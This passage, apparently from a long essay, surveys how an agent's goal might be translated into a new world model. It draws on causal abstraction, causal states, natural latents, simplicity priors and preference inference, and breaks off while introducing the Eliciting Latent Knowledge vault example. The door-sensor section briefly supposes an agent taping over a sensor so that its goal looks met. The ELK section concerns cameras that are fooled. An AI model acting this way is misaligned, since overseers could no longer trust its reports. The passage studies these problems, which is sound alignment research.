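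However, the requirement alone does not determine whether the switch corresponds to x or y. "Set the switch to on" can be paired with either "set x to on" or "set y to on", and each pairing satisfies the equation when combined with the matching grouping. An agent's actions need no translation, because the same motor command appears in both models. Here, though, ω translates the interventions, so the ambiguity about states extends to interventions.

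Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformations allow too much, giving examples of significantly different models that count as exact transformations of each other. A convenient choice of probabilities or a separately chosen ω can hide the difference between such models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that a transformation remains exact even if one rearranges values that happen to have the same probability, although the rearrangement has no causal meaning.

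Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions. In abstraction, τ determines which coarse intervention corresponds to each detailed one. In constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must also summarise its own separate cluster of detailed variables. For example, a detailed model of an election might have 99 voters and two advertisements that can influence them, and a coarse model might replace the individual votes with totals for three groups. Interventions on the advertisements carry over directly, but forcing one voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, so the summary works only for a limited set of interventions.

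The stricter definitions exclude the constant map, since τ has to be an ordinary function that reaches every coarse state. They can also rule out a map that erases something important. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which applies the theory to the inner workings of neural networks, describes a variable that is 0 or 1 and a second that equals the first plus two. If one merges the first variable's two values and keeps the second variable, the abstraction fails, because the paper's coarse model allows the second variable to be either 2 or 3 while the detailed model gives a single value.

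But x and y both pass. We can put x in the switch's cluster and leave y out, or do the reverse, and each choice gives a constructive abstraction with its own interventions.

The stricter definitions also depend on how the detailed model divides the world into variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show this with two bits, x and y. Suppose we keep y and replace x with d, which is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they agree. The pair (d, y) contains the same information as (x, y), but "set x to 0" becomes "make d equal to y", which doesn't fix a variable at a constant value. So the constructive abstraction fails after the change of variables, although the world has not changed. Zaghw and colleagues prove that the only recodings guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction are those that change the coordinates within each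 cluster and then possibly reorder the clusters. That helps if the detailed model comes with the right clusters, but De Blanc's models are bare tables of states and don't come with any.

Other recent work also gets uniqueness only by adding assumptions:

- *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) notes that several maps may be compatible with the same detailed and coarse distributions, and concludes that one should generally expect a class of equivalent answers unless one supplies more structure.
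- *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) does identify coarse variables from detailed measurements, but assumes that a few hidden factors carry the causal effects between the detailed variables, along with a further technical condition.
- *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes a coarse model that passes the consistency test only because a detailed variable's influences along different paths cancel out. It adds an assumption that forbids such cancellation.
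- Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, extend the theory to cases like cholesterol, where detailed interventions with different effects correspond to one coarse intervention. This makes more maps admissible.

Interventions help with translating a goal, but mostly when the agent can already match them across the two models, and the definitions of causal abstraction don't supply that match. If a designer can point to a physical button and say "this turns it on", and the button changes only x, the meaning is settled.

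### Which of the grouped states were wanted

Even when only one grouping fits, one can't tell from a coarse state which of the detailed states inside it the designer wanted. For example, Kemeny and Snell calculate a coarse chain by spreading probability over the states in a group, taking a step in the detailed chain, and adding up the results by group. They use equal weights for convenience, but point out that any other weights within the group would give the same coarse chain, so the weights can't be recovered from it.

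If "on" means that x is on, the translated utility is 1 whether y is on or off. This default comes from composing U with φ, and it may be wrong. Suppose y is on when the machine is overheating, which the designer had never thought about. The agent would value an overheating machine that is on as much as a cool one that is on. A utility function worth 1 only when x is on and y is off might be much closer to what the designer wanted, but the old model gives no reason to choose it.

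It is sometimes right to treat different detailed states equally. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses multiple realizability, the philosophical term for cases where one higher-level state can arise from many different lower-level ones. Two people with burns may both be in pain even though their patterns of brain activity differ, and we would want an agent to recognise this. Pärnpuu argues that simple laws linking the terms of one theory to those of another can't guarantee that the agent picks out the right concept in such cases. More observation may help, but sometimes the agent would have to understand the theories behind the two models.

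An agent that acts on a coarse goal also has to choose one of the detailed ways to achieve it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) similarly notes that one coarse intervention may correspond to several detailed ones. To test their theory, Zaghw and colleagues needed an extra rule, so they picked the detailed value closest to the current one. This requires information that the coarse model doesn't contain. The rule would be cautious for an agent with a goal, because it changes little beyond what the goal requires. But "closest" depends on the coordinates used to describe the cluster, and a recoding within the cluster can change which value is closest while preserving every constructive abstraction.

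## The view that predictions single out the right concepts

When several groupings of a model's states fit equally well, structure alone gives no reason to choose among them. Some researchers start from predictions instead, because any concept defined from predictions alone is available in every model that makes those predictions. A goal that used only such concepts would keep its meaning in any new model that made the same predictions. Causal states group past observations by the future they lead an observer to expect. Researchers studying natural latents look for hidden variables that every adequate explanation of the data must contain.

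### Histories that predict the same future

A history is everything an observer has seen so far. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call two histories h and h′ equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′), for every future.

A causal state is a class of equivalent histories. The definition uses only observations and their probabilities, so nobody has to choose a set of hidden states first.

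The Even Process, which Barnett and Crutchfield describe in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), is small enough to work through by hand. It is a stream of 0s and 1s in which every block of 1s has even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an unpaired 1, the next symbol must be 1.

| History ends in | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Causal state |
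|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Even |
| 01 | 1 | Odd |
| 011 | 1/2 | Even |
| 0111 | 1 | Odd |

Histories ending in 0 and in 011 agree about the next symbol and everything after it, because the rule depends only on whether the current block has an even or odd number of 1s. So there are two causal states, "even" and "odd". From "even", a 0 leads back to "even" and a 1 leads to "odd". From "odd", the next symbol must be 1, which leads back to "even". The process moves to "odd" after half of its visits to "even" and stays there for only one step, so it spends two thirds of its time in "even". These two states are enough for perfect forecasting. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough, because a run of 1s can be any length and has to be counted from the last 0.

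Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of grouping histories. A grouping is sufficient for prediction if knowing the group gives forecasts as good as knowing the whole history. They prove that the causal states are sufficient, and that no sufficient grouping needs less memory, measured as the average number of bits needed to record the current group. Any sufficient grouping that needs equally little memory is the same as the causal states, except perhaps for histories with zero probability.

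The proof relies on the fact that mixing histories with different forecasts always raises average uncertainty. Suppose a rival grouping put all histories into one group. Its user would expect a 1 with probability 2/3 every time, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.918 bits about the next symbol. Someone who knew the causal state would face one bit of uncertainty in "even" and none in "odd", an average of 0.667 bits. A sufficient grouping must therefore keep each group inside a single causal state, so the group determines the causal state. It may split a causal state further, for instance by recording whether the last symbol was a 0, but then it uses extra memory. If it uses no extra memory, the causal state must also determine the group, and the two groupings coincide.

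Barnett and Crutchfield extended the definition and the uniqueness theorem to processes that respond to inputs, such as an agent's actions. A history then includes past actions, and two histories are equivalent if they give the same forecasts under every sequence of future actions.

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) apply this to simulated environments for testing AI agents before deployment. They want the simplest simulation that no agent could distinguish from the full one. They merge states only if the merger passes Kemeny and Snell's test for each action and the merged states give the same observation probabilities. They prove that every model whose states carry only information from the past reduces this way to the causal-state model, apart from the states' names.

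### What merging does to symmetries and goals

A model made of causal states has no symmetry of the kind that caused problems for de Blanc's proposal. A symmetry can only exchange states that give the same forecasts, and any two causal states differ in at least one forecast. For example, a process that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, and exchanging them would require exchanging the symbols 0 and 1 as well.

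This also makes the translation unique. Suppose f and g are both isomorphisms from one causal-state model to another. Applying f and then undoing g gives a symmetry of the first model. That symmetry must be the identity, so f and g are the same map. De Blanc's first two requirements, which conflict in models with symmetries, are therefore compatible here. If an agent's old and new models make the same forecasts, the agent can reduce both to causal states and match each new state with the old one that gives the same forecasts.

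Merging states that give the same predictions preserves a goal only if the goal assigns the same value to all of them. When two identical corridors become one, a goal that valued them differently is reduced to an average. The loss is greater in the one-switch model, whose sensors give no information about the switch. All histories in that model give the same predictions, so it shrinks to a single state and the goal is lost.

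Merging can also erase the distinction between outcomes that no symmetry exchanges. Suppose an agent holds a parcel and has two buttons. The left button sends the parcel to a hospital, the right button sends it to a warehouse, and the agent never observes anything more about it either way. The two outcomes are not interchangeable in the model, because different buttons lead to them. If the new model were an exact copy of the old one, there would be only one isomorphism, and it would preserve a goal of getting the parcel to the hospital. But after the delivery, the predicted future is the same whichever button the agent pressed, so the two outcomes belong to one causal state, and a utility function over causal states must value them equally. The predictive view therefore makes the goal meaningless, even though it is clear on the structural view.

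A defender of the predictive view can answer that the definition covers all possible future actions. If the agent could ever walk to the hospital and look, the two histories would give different forecasts for that action and would stay separate. Merging therefore removes only distinctions the agent could never discover. That loss is small for most everyday goals but serious for goals about what happens after the agent is switched off, or about people it will never hear from again, and designers may well have such goals.

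Some evidence suggests that networks trained on prediction learn states of roughly this kind. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from processes with known hidden structure. For each history, one can calculate the correct probabilities of the hidden states, called a belief state. In one of the processes, the belief states form a fractal when plotted. They found a two-dimensional projection of the network's internal activity that closely resembled this fractal, and the resemblance was closer when the network predicted better.

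Rosas and colleagues point out that different beliefs about hidden states can lead to the same forecasts, and that merging these beliefs turns belief states into causal states. A network that stores beliefs might therefore keep distinctions that causal states drop. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, cite several later studies of belief states in neural networks and suggest looking for a network's beliefs about itself as well as about its environment.

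### How the choice of forecasts changes the concepts

The uniqueness theorem applies once someone has decided what to predict and how far ahead. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that if two histories differ only in their forecasts beyond some number of steps, merging them saves memory without making shorter forecasts worse. An agent that checked its forecasts only a day ahead could therefore lack a concept for a leak that takes a month to show.

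The range of possible actions matters too. Baltieri and colleagues give an example with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and another leaves it unchanged. Either way, the agent then gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose 90% of readings are correct. While the agent leaves the bit unchanged, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. The number of 1s minus the number of 0s can be any integer, and each value gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states.

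Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a simple controller that holds the bit at most twice before resetting it. Long runs of holding never occur, and five causal states are enough to predict everything that does. If someone stated a goal in terms of these five states and the agent later began to hold the bit for longer, the goal would have no definite meaning in the new situations.

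They also show that predicting the environment's responses, the agent's own actions, or both together can require different groupings of the same histories. The phrase "the concepts that prediction requires" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is being predicted.

The exception for histories with zero probability may matter more for goals than for forecasting. The classification of histories that never happen does not affect a forecast's accuracy. But an agent with a better model may find ways to bring about situations that its old model treated as impossible, and the old causal states do not determine the value of those situations.

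Causal states also do not always describe causes, despite their name. *Causal blankets* (2020) warns that these states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only when the observer sees the whole system. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem compares groupings of histories, while many goals concern hidden facts about the world. Rosas and colleagues show that uniqueness can fail for models whose hidden states carry more information than the past reveals. Merging equivalent states in such a model usually doesn't produce the smallest possible model, and different starting points can end in different models that can't be merged any further. Allowing negative "probabilities" makes it possible to reach a true minimum, but the hidden states then can't be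 simulated and are hard to interpret.

The theorem doesn't help when the old and new models make different forecasts. An agent that mistook the Even Process for a biased coin would expect a 1 with probability 2/3 and would have only one causal state. After learning the rule, it would have two, and the theorem doesn't connect a goal stated before the discovery to either state.

### Variables that every explanation must contain

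Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently. Each agent's model contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

The result depends on two conditions:

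- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the latent. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, early rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they give information about the bias. Once one knows the bias, the rolls are independent.
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough to determine the latent by itself. In a picture of a bicycle, for example, one could read off the bicycle's colour from any of several small patches.

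A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about a distant portion.

Their main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The proof is short when the variables have finitely many values and both conditions hold exactly. Let M be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Fix a value of M. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. Let p be the probability that f(X₁) equals a given value r. Since g(X₂) always equals f(X₁), it also equals r with probability p. By independence, both equal r with probability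 p². But they are always equal, so this probability is also p. Therefore p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1 for every r, so anyone who knows M can work out R with certainty.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, meaning that it explains the connection between the same two observations, then hers is a function of his. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information and differ only in how they label it. Symmetry doesn't make the translation ambiguous here, because the observations determine which of Alice's values corresponds to which of Bob's.

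Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, learning X₂ can't reveal anything more about X₁. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it has to be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. So natural latents are the only mediating latents with guaranteed translations. Other latents may still have translations into a particular model, but Alice can't count on it in advance.

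The requirement that Alice's latent mediates rules out the degenerate case in which her latent is a constant, which a reader of the online version pointed out. A constant carries no information, but it always translates because every variable determines it. The constant map in the switch example passed the test for dynamics for the same reason.

### Causal states that are natural latents, and one that is not

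The two approaches can be connected by taking X₁ to be the whole past of a process and X₂ to be its whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that past and future are independent given the current causal state, so the causal state is a mediator. The past determines the causal state by definition, so it is a natural latent if the future determines it too.

In the Even Process, someone who saw only the future could work out the current state, because the number of 1s before the next 0 is even if the state is "even" and odd if it is "odd". By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any hidden variable that accounts for the link between past and future must contain the distinction between the two states, even if it belongs to a model that looks nothing like Shalizi and Crutchfield's.

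Barnett and Crutchfield's Golden Mean Process is different. It never produces two 0s in a row, and after a 1 the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its two causal states correspond to whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. Suppose the next symbol is 1. This is certain after a 0 and has probability 1/2 after a 1, but the process produces 1s twice as often as 0s, so the two states are equally likely to have preceded it. Later symbols don't help tell the states apart, because their probabilities depend only on that 1.

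The last symbol therefore mediates between past and future but isn't redundant. The next symbol, treated as a hidden fact that the process has already fixed, explains the link equally well. It is also a mediator, and neither latent determines the other. The uniqueness theorem for causal states excludes the second latent because the past doesn't determine it, but a model with hidden variables can include such latents.

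### Approximate natural latents

Real observations seldom meet the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fall short. The error in redundancy is the uncertainty that remains about the latent, in bits, after one sees only one of the observations. The error in mediation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the observations are exactly independent given the latent. The theorem becomes an inequality:

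uncertainty about R given M ≤ (mediation error) + 2 × (redundancy error).

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The first median is nearly redundant because one can usually guess it from the second batch, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is at most 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and so contributes no error.

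These numbers are small, but they are averages, and most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such coins make up about 6% of the range, and for them the median is almost as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Overall, the two medians disagree in slightly under 2% of cases. A goal that depended on the median would translate well into a goal about the bias for most coins but poorly for nearly fair ones, so the averages would be little help to an agent that dealt mainly with nearly fair coins.

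### Two sensors that agree nine times in ten

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each of the two observations alone determines the same quantity, and the observations are independent given that quantity. Two bits that usually agree don't meet this condition.

Suppose two sensors report whether a door is shut, with 1 for shut and 0 for open. Each reports 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Alice's latent is the first sensor's reading and Bob's is the second's. Both latents mediate, since each is one of the observations. A third agent, Carol, assumes the door has a hidden true state that each sensor independently misreports about 5.3% of the time. This also gives 90% agreement, because the sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.9).

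The three models make identical predictions about the readings, but they differ over whether the door is shut:

| First reading, second reading | How often | Alice's probability of "shut" | Bob's | Carol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 1, 0 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

No exact natural latent exists here. All four combinations of readings can occur, so any variable that can be computed with certainty from each reading alone must be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the readings tend to agree. Alice's latent isn't a useful approximation either. Its mediation error is zero, but knowing the second reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the first. The general bound is therefore 0.94 bits, which is almost as large as the 1 bit the variable contains.

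If the agent's goal is to keep the door shut, Alice and Bob disagree in one case in ten about whether it has succeeded. That rate holds only while nobody interferes with the sensors. An agent with Alice's version of the goal could tape over the first sensor to make it read 1, and the two versions could then disagree much more often. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to a fixed set of predictions about the observations, so agreement in ordinary conditions doesn't determine what the latents mean after an action like this.

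More evidence can create a natural latent. Suppose Carol is right and the door stays put while each sensor takes nine readings, all with independent errors. The two sensors' majority readings will then disagree less than once in ten thousand cases, so the majority reading is very nearly a natural latent. Alice could still use all nine of her sensor's readings as her latent, but anyone could recover the majority from them, as the theorem requires. Ordinary objects leave many independent traces, so this is probably the best argument that prediction can fix the meaning of everyday concepts.

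The argument depends on the errors being independent. If the first sensor is slightly misaligned and misreads a particular door position every time, eight more readings will repeat the mistake. The two majorities could still disagree in one case in ten.

### What the agents have to share

The guarantee requires the agents to agree on how to divide what they see into separate observations. Suppose the two door sensors always agreed, so that their common reading was an exact natural latent. Someone could record the same data as the first reading and a note of whether the second reading matched it. The note would always be "matched", so it would be independent of the first reading, and the only exact natural latent would be a constant. The shared concept would be lost, although the data would contain as much information as before.

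The choice of scale has a similar effect with physical objects. The temperature of a gas is nearly redundant over large portions, because each portion is enough to give an accurate temperature, but far from redundant over molecules, because the speed of a single molecule is only weak evidence of it. Similarly, for 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations, because the error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

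Requiring agreement on the division is less demanding if the two observations are separated in space or time, as Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them. In one of their examples, some feature almost certainly stays the same for a long period while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. That feature should then be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end of the period, so two agents that both divide the world into earlier and later would have a reason to share the concept. The agents also don't need to agree about everything they observe. In reply to a reader's question, Wentworth and Lorell confirmed that it's enough for the redundant variable to be recoverable from each of two distinct observations, but that one observation isn't enough.

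The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions about those observations. One reader suggested that a version for approximate agreement would be very powerful, because even a superintelligent system would then need approximate counterparts of human concepts wherever it didn't predict much better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell agreed with the reasoning but said that the theorems aren't always robust to small disagreements about the observations. They mentioned another version, based on program length, that is robust. Their published theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but this doesn't cover the most common reason for changing models, which is that the new one predicts better.

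They have also had to withdraw a stronger claim. An earlier version of the theory used a looser kind of latent, which they call stochastic, with weaker guarantees. When they posted the new paper, they reported a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate latent of the stricter kind exists too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and described the problem as open. The theorem about mediators and redundant variables doesn't depend on this proof, but the flaw makes it less certain how often the stricter kind of latent exists in practice.

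Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and an agent still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with two people who share a concept but do not yet know which word the other uses for it. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, they warned against applying the results directly to large language models and said they were working first on a more complete theory of agency.

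Another reader objected that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, and Wentworth and Lorell accepted this. Suppose someone wants a friend to be happy, and the friend is good at hiding unhappiness. The friend's messages, photographs and conversations may all agree because they reflect the same cheerful manner. The natural latent across these observations is the manner, and a model that explained them perfectly could contain the manner and nothing about the friend's feelings. A goal about happiness would then have no guaranteed translation, even though one about the cheerful manner would translate very well.

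## The view that the simplest map is the right one

On this view, when several maps match the predictions equally well, the agent should adopt the one that takes the shortest computer program to carry out. Unlike the theorem about natural latents, this rule gives an answer even for hidden facts that the observations don't determine.

### The case for the shortest map

Exact matching allows some strange maps, and preferring simple maps rules out most of them. Take the old model with one switch and the new model with two bits, x and y. Suppose the new model also records the machine's serial number, which has 1,000 possible values. A map could then match the switch to x for some serial numbers and to y for the rest. Every such map reproduces the old dynamics exactly, because a machine's serial number never changes. Each serial number allows two choices, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such maps.

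"Always x" and "always y" have short descriptions. Most of the other maps are little more than lists of a thousand arbitrary choices. In any programming language, fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description shorter than 990 bits, because there are too few programs that short.

An agent that accepts simplicity as a guide to models also has a reason to accept it for maps. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of observations, so the agent has to prefer some of them at the start. The usual formal version of Occam's razor prefers short programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed reference machine. Writing L for length, a rule that chose a new model M₁ and a map φ together would minimise

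L(M₁) + L(observations, given M₁) + L(φ, given M₀ and M₁)

The first term is the length of the new model. The second is the number of bits needed to record the observations using the model's forecasts, which is small when the model predicts well. The third is the number of extra bits needed to specify the map once both models are known. If the map is only approximate, a fourth term could add the length of the corrections it needs.

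Maps can also be weighted by their length. A map L bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. An agent that couldn't choose one map could average the translated utilities using these weights.

The constant map, which sends every new state to the same distribution, is about as short as a map can be, so simplicity can only be used to choose among maps that have already passed some test for preserving the goal's distinctions. Minimising the combined length of the model and the map also lets the goal influence the agent's beliefs. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one takes 500 bits and needs a 40-bit map, while the other takes 510 bits and needs a 12-bit map. The first model is 10 bits shorter, so it is favoured by about 1,000 to 1 as a description of the world. But the totals are 540 and 522 bits, so the agent would adopt the less likely model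 because its goal is easier to state in that model. It seems safer to choose the model first and then the map.

### How the choice of language changes the answer

The length of a program depends on its language. The main reassurance is the invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates with LISP and Python. Putting a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of any Python program produces a LISP program. So the shortest LISP description of an object exceeds the shortest Python description by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. For any two general-purpose languages, there is therefore a constant c such that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of any object differ by at most c.

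This is reassuring when one map is much simpler than another. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrey Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to agree on description lengths to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That should usually be enough to prefer a ten-bit rule to a list of a thousand arbitrary choices. But for short descriptions, the constant can be larger than the lengths being compared. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short strings, calls this a fundamental problem, since any string has minimal complexity on some machine.

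The choice between x and y is an example. Suppose that in one language "on means x" takes 10 bits and "on means y" takes 13, perhaps because the language gives shorter codes to variables earlier in a list. The odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, in favour of x. A language that lists the variables in the opposite order reverses the odds.

| Language | "On means x" | "On means y" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 10 bits | 13 bits | 8 to 1 for x |
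| Variables in the opposite order | 13 bits | 10 bits | 8 to 1 for y |
| First language with a special code for y | 11 bits | 1 bit | 1,024 to 1 for y |

The last row uses a trick from *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), which is to change an existing language so that a very short program produces the same output as a chosen long one. Here the single symbol 0 stands for "on means y", and every other program begins with an added 1, which makes it one bit longer.

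These differences affect what the agent does. If it can keep only one of the two bits on, the first language leads it to keep x on, and the other two lead it to keep y on. Similarly, if the rooms in the two identical corridors are numbered, "keep the same order" may be a slightly shorter map than "swap the corridors", so the agent's goal would depend on the order in which training happened to store the rooms.

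The choice of language matters much less for prediction, because evidence can outweigh the initial odds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when this kind of simplicity is used to predict a computable sequence without randomness, a change of language adds at most a constant number of errors. Suppose one hypothesis is 3 bits longer than its rival but correctly predicts each symbol with certainty, while the rival gives even odds. The two are level after three symbols, and after ten the longer hypothesis leads by 128 to 1. When two maps match predictions equally well, odds of 8 to 1 between them stay at 8 to 1 however much the agent observes.

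Hutter's reward-maximising agent AIXI, which weights programs by their length, has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that with some choices of language, AIXI explores too little to discover its mistake and keeps its initial bias indefinitely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point and notes that adding exploration can reduce the problem. But exploration would not help an agent choose between x and y if both maps matched exactly, because no observation would favour either.

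One could look for a natural choice of language for measuring length, for instance by allowing only languages with a short interpreter on some reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) describes the resulting regress, in which one would use Occam's razor to choose the simplest measure of simplicity.

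### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, tested simplicity on a closely related problem. An observer knows a person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain the policy with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The pair is compatible if p(R) equals the policy. As with the maps, the evidence can only test R and p together, so simplicity has to determine how to separate them.

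Consider a man who wants to give up smoking but keeps lighting cigarettes. At least five kinds of pair fit his behaviour:

| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Mostly to be healthy | He pursues this but gives in to cravings |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He follows his policy whatever he wants |
| Greedy | To do exactly what he does in each situation | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
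| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever he does in each situation | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Negated | The exact opposite of the intended reward | He plans as in the intended pair, but for the reverse of what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. Their proof starts from the shortest compatible pair. One short instruction applies that pair's planner to its reward to recover the policy, and another turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. For example, the greedy pair's reward is just 1 for the action in the policy and 0 for anything else. If a language can express these instructions in at most c extra bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest possible. The negated pair is also within c bits of the intended one, because it only adds two minus signs.

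An AI system that maximised the wrong reward could do great harm. If it used the reward from the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to help the man, and if it used the one from the negated pair, it would work against his health.

Being within c bits of the shortest pair is not the same as being equally likely, however. If c is 100 and the intended pair is the shortest, the weights could favour it over a degenerate pair by as much as 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. So the argument also needs the intended pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, with three supporting reasons:

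- The intended pair has to specify human biases in detail, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
- People disagree about which behaviour is rational, so a particular pair includes choices that the behaviour does not determine.
- People have looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour for a long time without success.

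These reasons are weaker than the proof. Human behaviour is very complex, so a complex planner and reward could still be the shortest way to generate it. A program can also contain information that its output doesn't reveal and still be no longer than other programs that produce the same output.

The argument may also prove too much, since the same reasoning would make simplicity useless for finding the laws of physics, and few people accept that conclusion. One can describe the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event, or with a complete list of events and laws that do nothing. The comparison has limits, because physical theories already clearly separate laws from starting conditions, while nobody knows whether a brain contains anything that divides neatly into a planner and a reward.

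The negated pair is harder to rule out. Negating both parts twice restores the original, so if negation makes one pair longer, it makes the other shorter. Which pair is shorter may depend on whether the language's built-in search finds the highest value or the lowest. Some engineers state goals as rewards to maximise and others as costs to minimise, and that choice shouldn't determine whether we conclude that someone wants to be healthy.

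Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails because the greedy pair has a trivial planner and the indifferent pair has a trivial reward. If the two parts must have similar lengths, a degenerate pair can still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others.

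Looking inside the agent gives more information. In another of their examples, a poker player with a full house has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she calls, she may have estimated from the cards that she would win, or from Bob's confident manner that she would lose. An observer could tell from her program which estimate she used, provided that the variable named "cards" really represents the cards. To know that, the observer has to translate the program's terms, which is the problem the tie-breaker was meant to solve.

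Recent work usually deals with the ambiguity by adding assumptions or data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how two fields infer preferences from behaviour. Skalse and colleagues found that many rewards fit the same behaviour even when the way of planning is known. For example, one can give every state an arbitrary bonus, add the discounted bonus to the reward when the person enters a state and subtract the full bonus when the person leaves, without changing the behaviour. The two fields choose among these rewards by making different assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that their average loss from mistakes eventually vanishes can infer only the action they prefer in each state. A specific model of how they make mistakes gives stronger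 guarantees.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) restate the point that simplicity is generally insufficient, and use labelled examples instead. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to infer rewards from new behaviour without an explicit model of planning. They prove that, with enough data, the method approaches the best possible inference if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. A designer could similarly label some states of a new world model with their meanings in the old one. But someone must be able to give the right labels, and the training examples must resemble the cases that matter later.

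### A reporter that translates and a reporter that imitates

Sometimes nobody can label the cases that matter. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The designers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

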